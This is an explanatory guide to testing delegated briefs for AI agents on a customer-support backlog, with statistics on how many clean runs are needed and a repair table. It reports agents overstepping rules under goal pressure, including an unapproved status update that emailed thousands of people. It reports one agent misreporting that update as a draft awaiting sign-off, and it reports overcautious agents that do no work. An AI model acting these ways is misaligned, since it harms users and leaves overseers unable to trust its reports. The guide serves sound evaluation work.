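Hardly any of the violations happened because the agent hadn't seen the rule. In 98.3% of the violations under pressure, the document's rule had been shown to the agent before it first used a work tool. A judge model reviewed a sample of 98 violations and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. The agent usually justified the violation by citing the user's goal. In one run, it noted that an emergency payment method was only for re-sending payments that a bank had returned, then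 used it for an ordinary payment that lacked a signature.

The experiment exaggerates how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because the rule conflicted with the goal in every task. Lee and colleagues also tested only one agent framework and no proprietary models. Two lessons for the brief still seem sound. A pointer to a file of rules may be much weaker than a rule in the brief itself, so the assistant should state the Friday rule even if it is also in the file. Nobody has tested, though, whether a subordinate gives a delegator's brief the same weight as a user's request. The assistant should also avoid phrases like "don't stop until it's fully done", which was part of the pressure in the experiment. The researchers also sent reminders whenever an agent stopped early, but in half of the runs where pressure led to a violation, the agent broke the rule before the first reminder.

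### Watching a realistic run

The assistant, or whoever maintains the brief, therefore needs to see what a subordinate does. A realistic test needs a copy of the support system with invented customers and about forty tickets, with the difficult cases scattered among ordinary ones. Nobody should tell the subordinate which tickets matter. It should have a working tool for sending email, but the test system should record the messages without delivering them. The assistant would remove this tool in real use, but the test includes it to check whether the subordinate obeys when it is able to send email.

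The outbox and the ticket log show whether the subordinate broke the rule, but its own report is not reliable evidence. In one run by Lee and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required approval, which notified 6,412 people by email. Its final report described the update as "still a draft awaiting Adaeze's sign-off". Models' general descriptions of their own behaviour are also unreliable. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models described their typical behaviour on everyday tasks, and all of them named "explicit admission" as their usual habit. It was the most common observed behaviour for only one of them.

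The status update also reveals a mistake in the assistant's reasoning about the data leak. Some status pages email their subscribers, but the assistant assumed that they don't, so it thought the notice wouldn't bother customers who wanted fewer messages. A realistic run would reveal this mistake, but asking fresh instances about the brief would not, because they have only the information the assistant gives them.

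Each run needs separate results for whether the subordinate kept the rule and whether it did the work. If the subordinate reads three tickets and stops, the fact that it contacted no customers doesn't show restraint. Lee and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b often used no work tool at all, so some of the runs in which it broke no rule show only that it failed to do the task. To check for excessive caution, they used a version of each task that had no rule, where the same action was permissible.

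For the support backlog, the matching test is a brief that omits the Friday rule and lets the subordinate send replies. If it still sends nothing, then sending nothing under the real brief is little evidence that it followed the rule. A reversed rule, such as "Answer everyone who has written in by tonight," is more revealing. The *ICLWorld* tasks came in three versions with different rules for the same goal, so an agent acting out of habit could satisfy at most one. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 75.7% of the computer tasks under one version and on 37.8% under all three. Some of that drop is inevitable when an agent has to succeed three times, but if a test uses only one rule, an agent can pass because its habit happens to match that rule.

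If a subordinate follows the rule but does poor work, rewriting the rule won't help. The subordinate may need better tools, a smaller task or a stronger model. If it does good work but breaks the rule, a wrong answer in the earlier test means it misunderstood the brief. If it answered correctly, it either didn't recognise the situation during the work or put the task ahead of the rule, and repeating the rule may not help. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), adding a decision rule to the prompt didn't reliably make any of three models follow it more often, and for one of them the difficulty was in applying the rule, not in knowing it.

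### How many runs are enough

Suppose the subordinate breaks the rule in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no violations in n runs is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

After 30 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095, or about 10%. After 300 clean runs, it is about 1%. Thirty clean runs therefore can't rule out a subordinate that emails customers in about one backlog in ten, and a single such email would break the company's promise of a quiet week.

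A few violations are not enough to show that one version of a brief is better than another. Suppose the full brief produces no violations in 30 runs, and the brief without examples produces three in 30. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would still happen about 24% of the time. With six violations against none, the figure is about 2%. A test this small can therefore detect an element that prevents many violations, but not one that prevents only an occasional violation.

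The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Three hundred runs on the same forty tickets show how the subordinate handles those tickets, but it may handle the next forty quite differently. It is better to vary the customers, the wording and the order of the tickets. Lee and colleagues ran each of their 97 scenarios in two variants, once per model and condition, instead of repeating a few scenarios many times. They treated the two variants of a scenario as a group when calculating the uncertainty of their results.

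Doing 300 realistic runs makes sense for a brief that a company will reuse every week, but not for delegating one support backlog. For a single job, the assistant can test the brief on a few cases with fresh instances, revise it where they go wrong, and remove the tools for sending messages and closing tickets. Removing the email tool prevents emails from being sent through it more reliably than any number of clean runs, but the assistant must still find out what the support system sends automatically.

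### From symptom to repair

| What you observe | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The rule isn't in the brief | The delegator forgot it or thought it irrelevant | Pin the rule, so that software attaches its exact text |
| Fresh instances disagree about a case | The wording is ambiguous | Add the reason, or a case the user has decided |
| They agree on a wrong answer | Their default reading is wrong, or an example misleads them | Give the user's answer and recheck the other examples |
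| They answer correctly, but the subordinate breaks the rule at work | It didn't recognise the situation, or it put the task first | Name the exact action, say that the rule outranks the task, and remove the tool |
| It keeps the rule but leaves the work unfinished | It is too cautious, or the work is too hard | Try a version without the rule, then widen its authority or simplify the task |
| It asks about everything | The brief gives it too little authority | List what it may decide by itself |
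| Its report doesn't match the log | It reported wrongly | Check the log and ask for ticket numbers |
| A tested brief stops working | The model or the support system has changed | Test it again |
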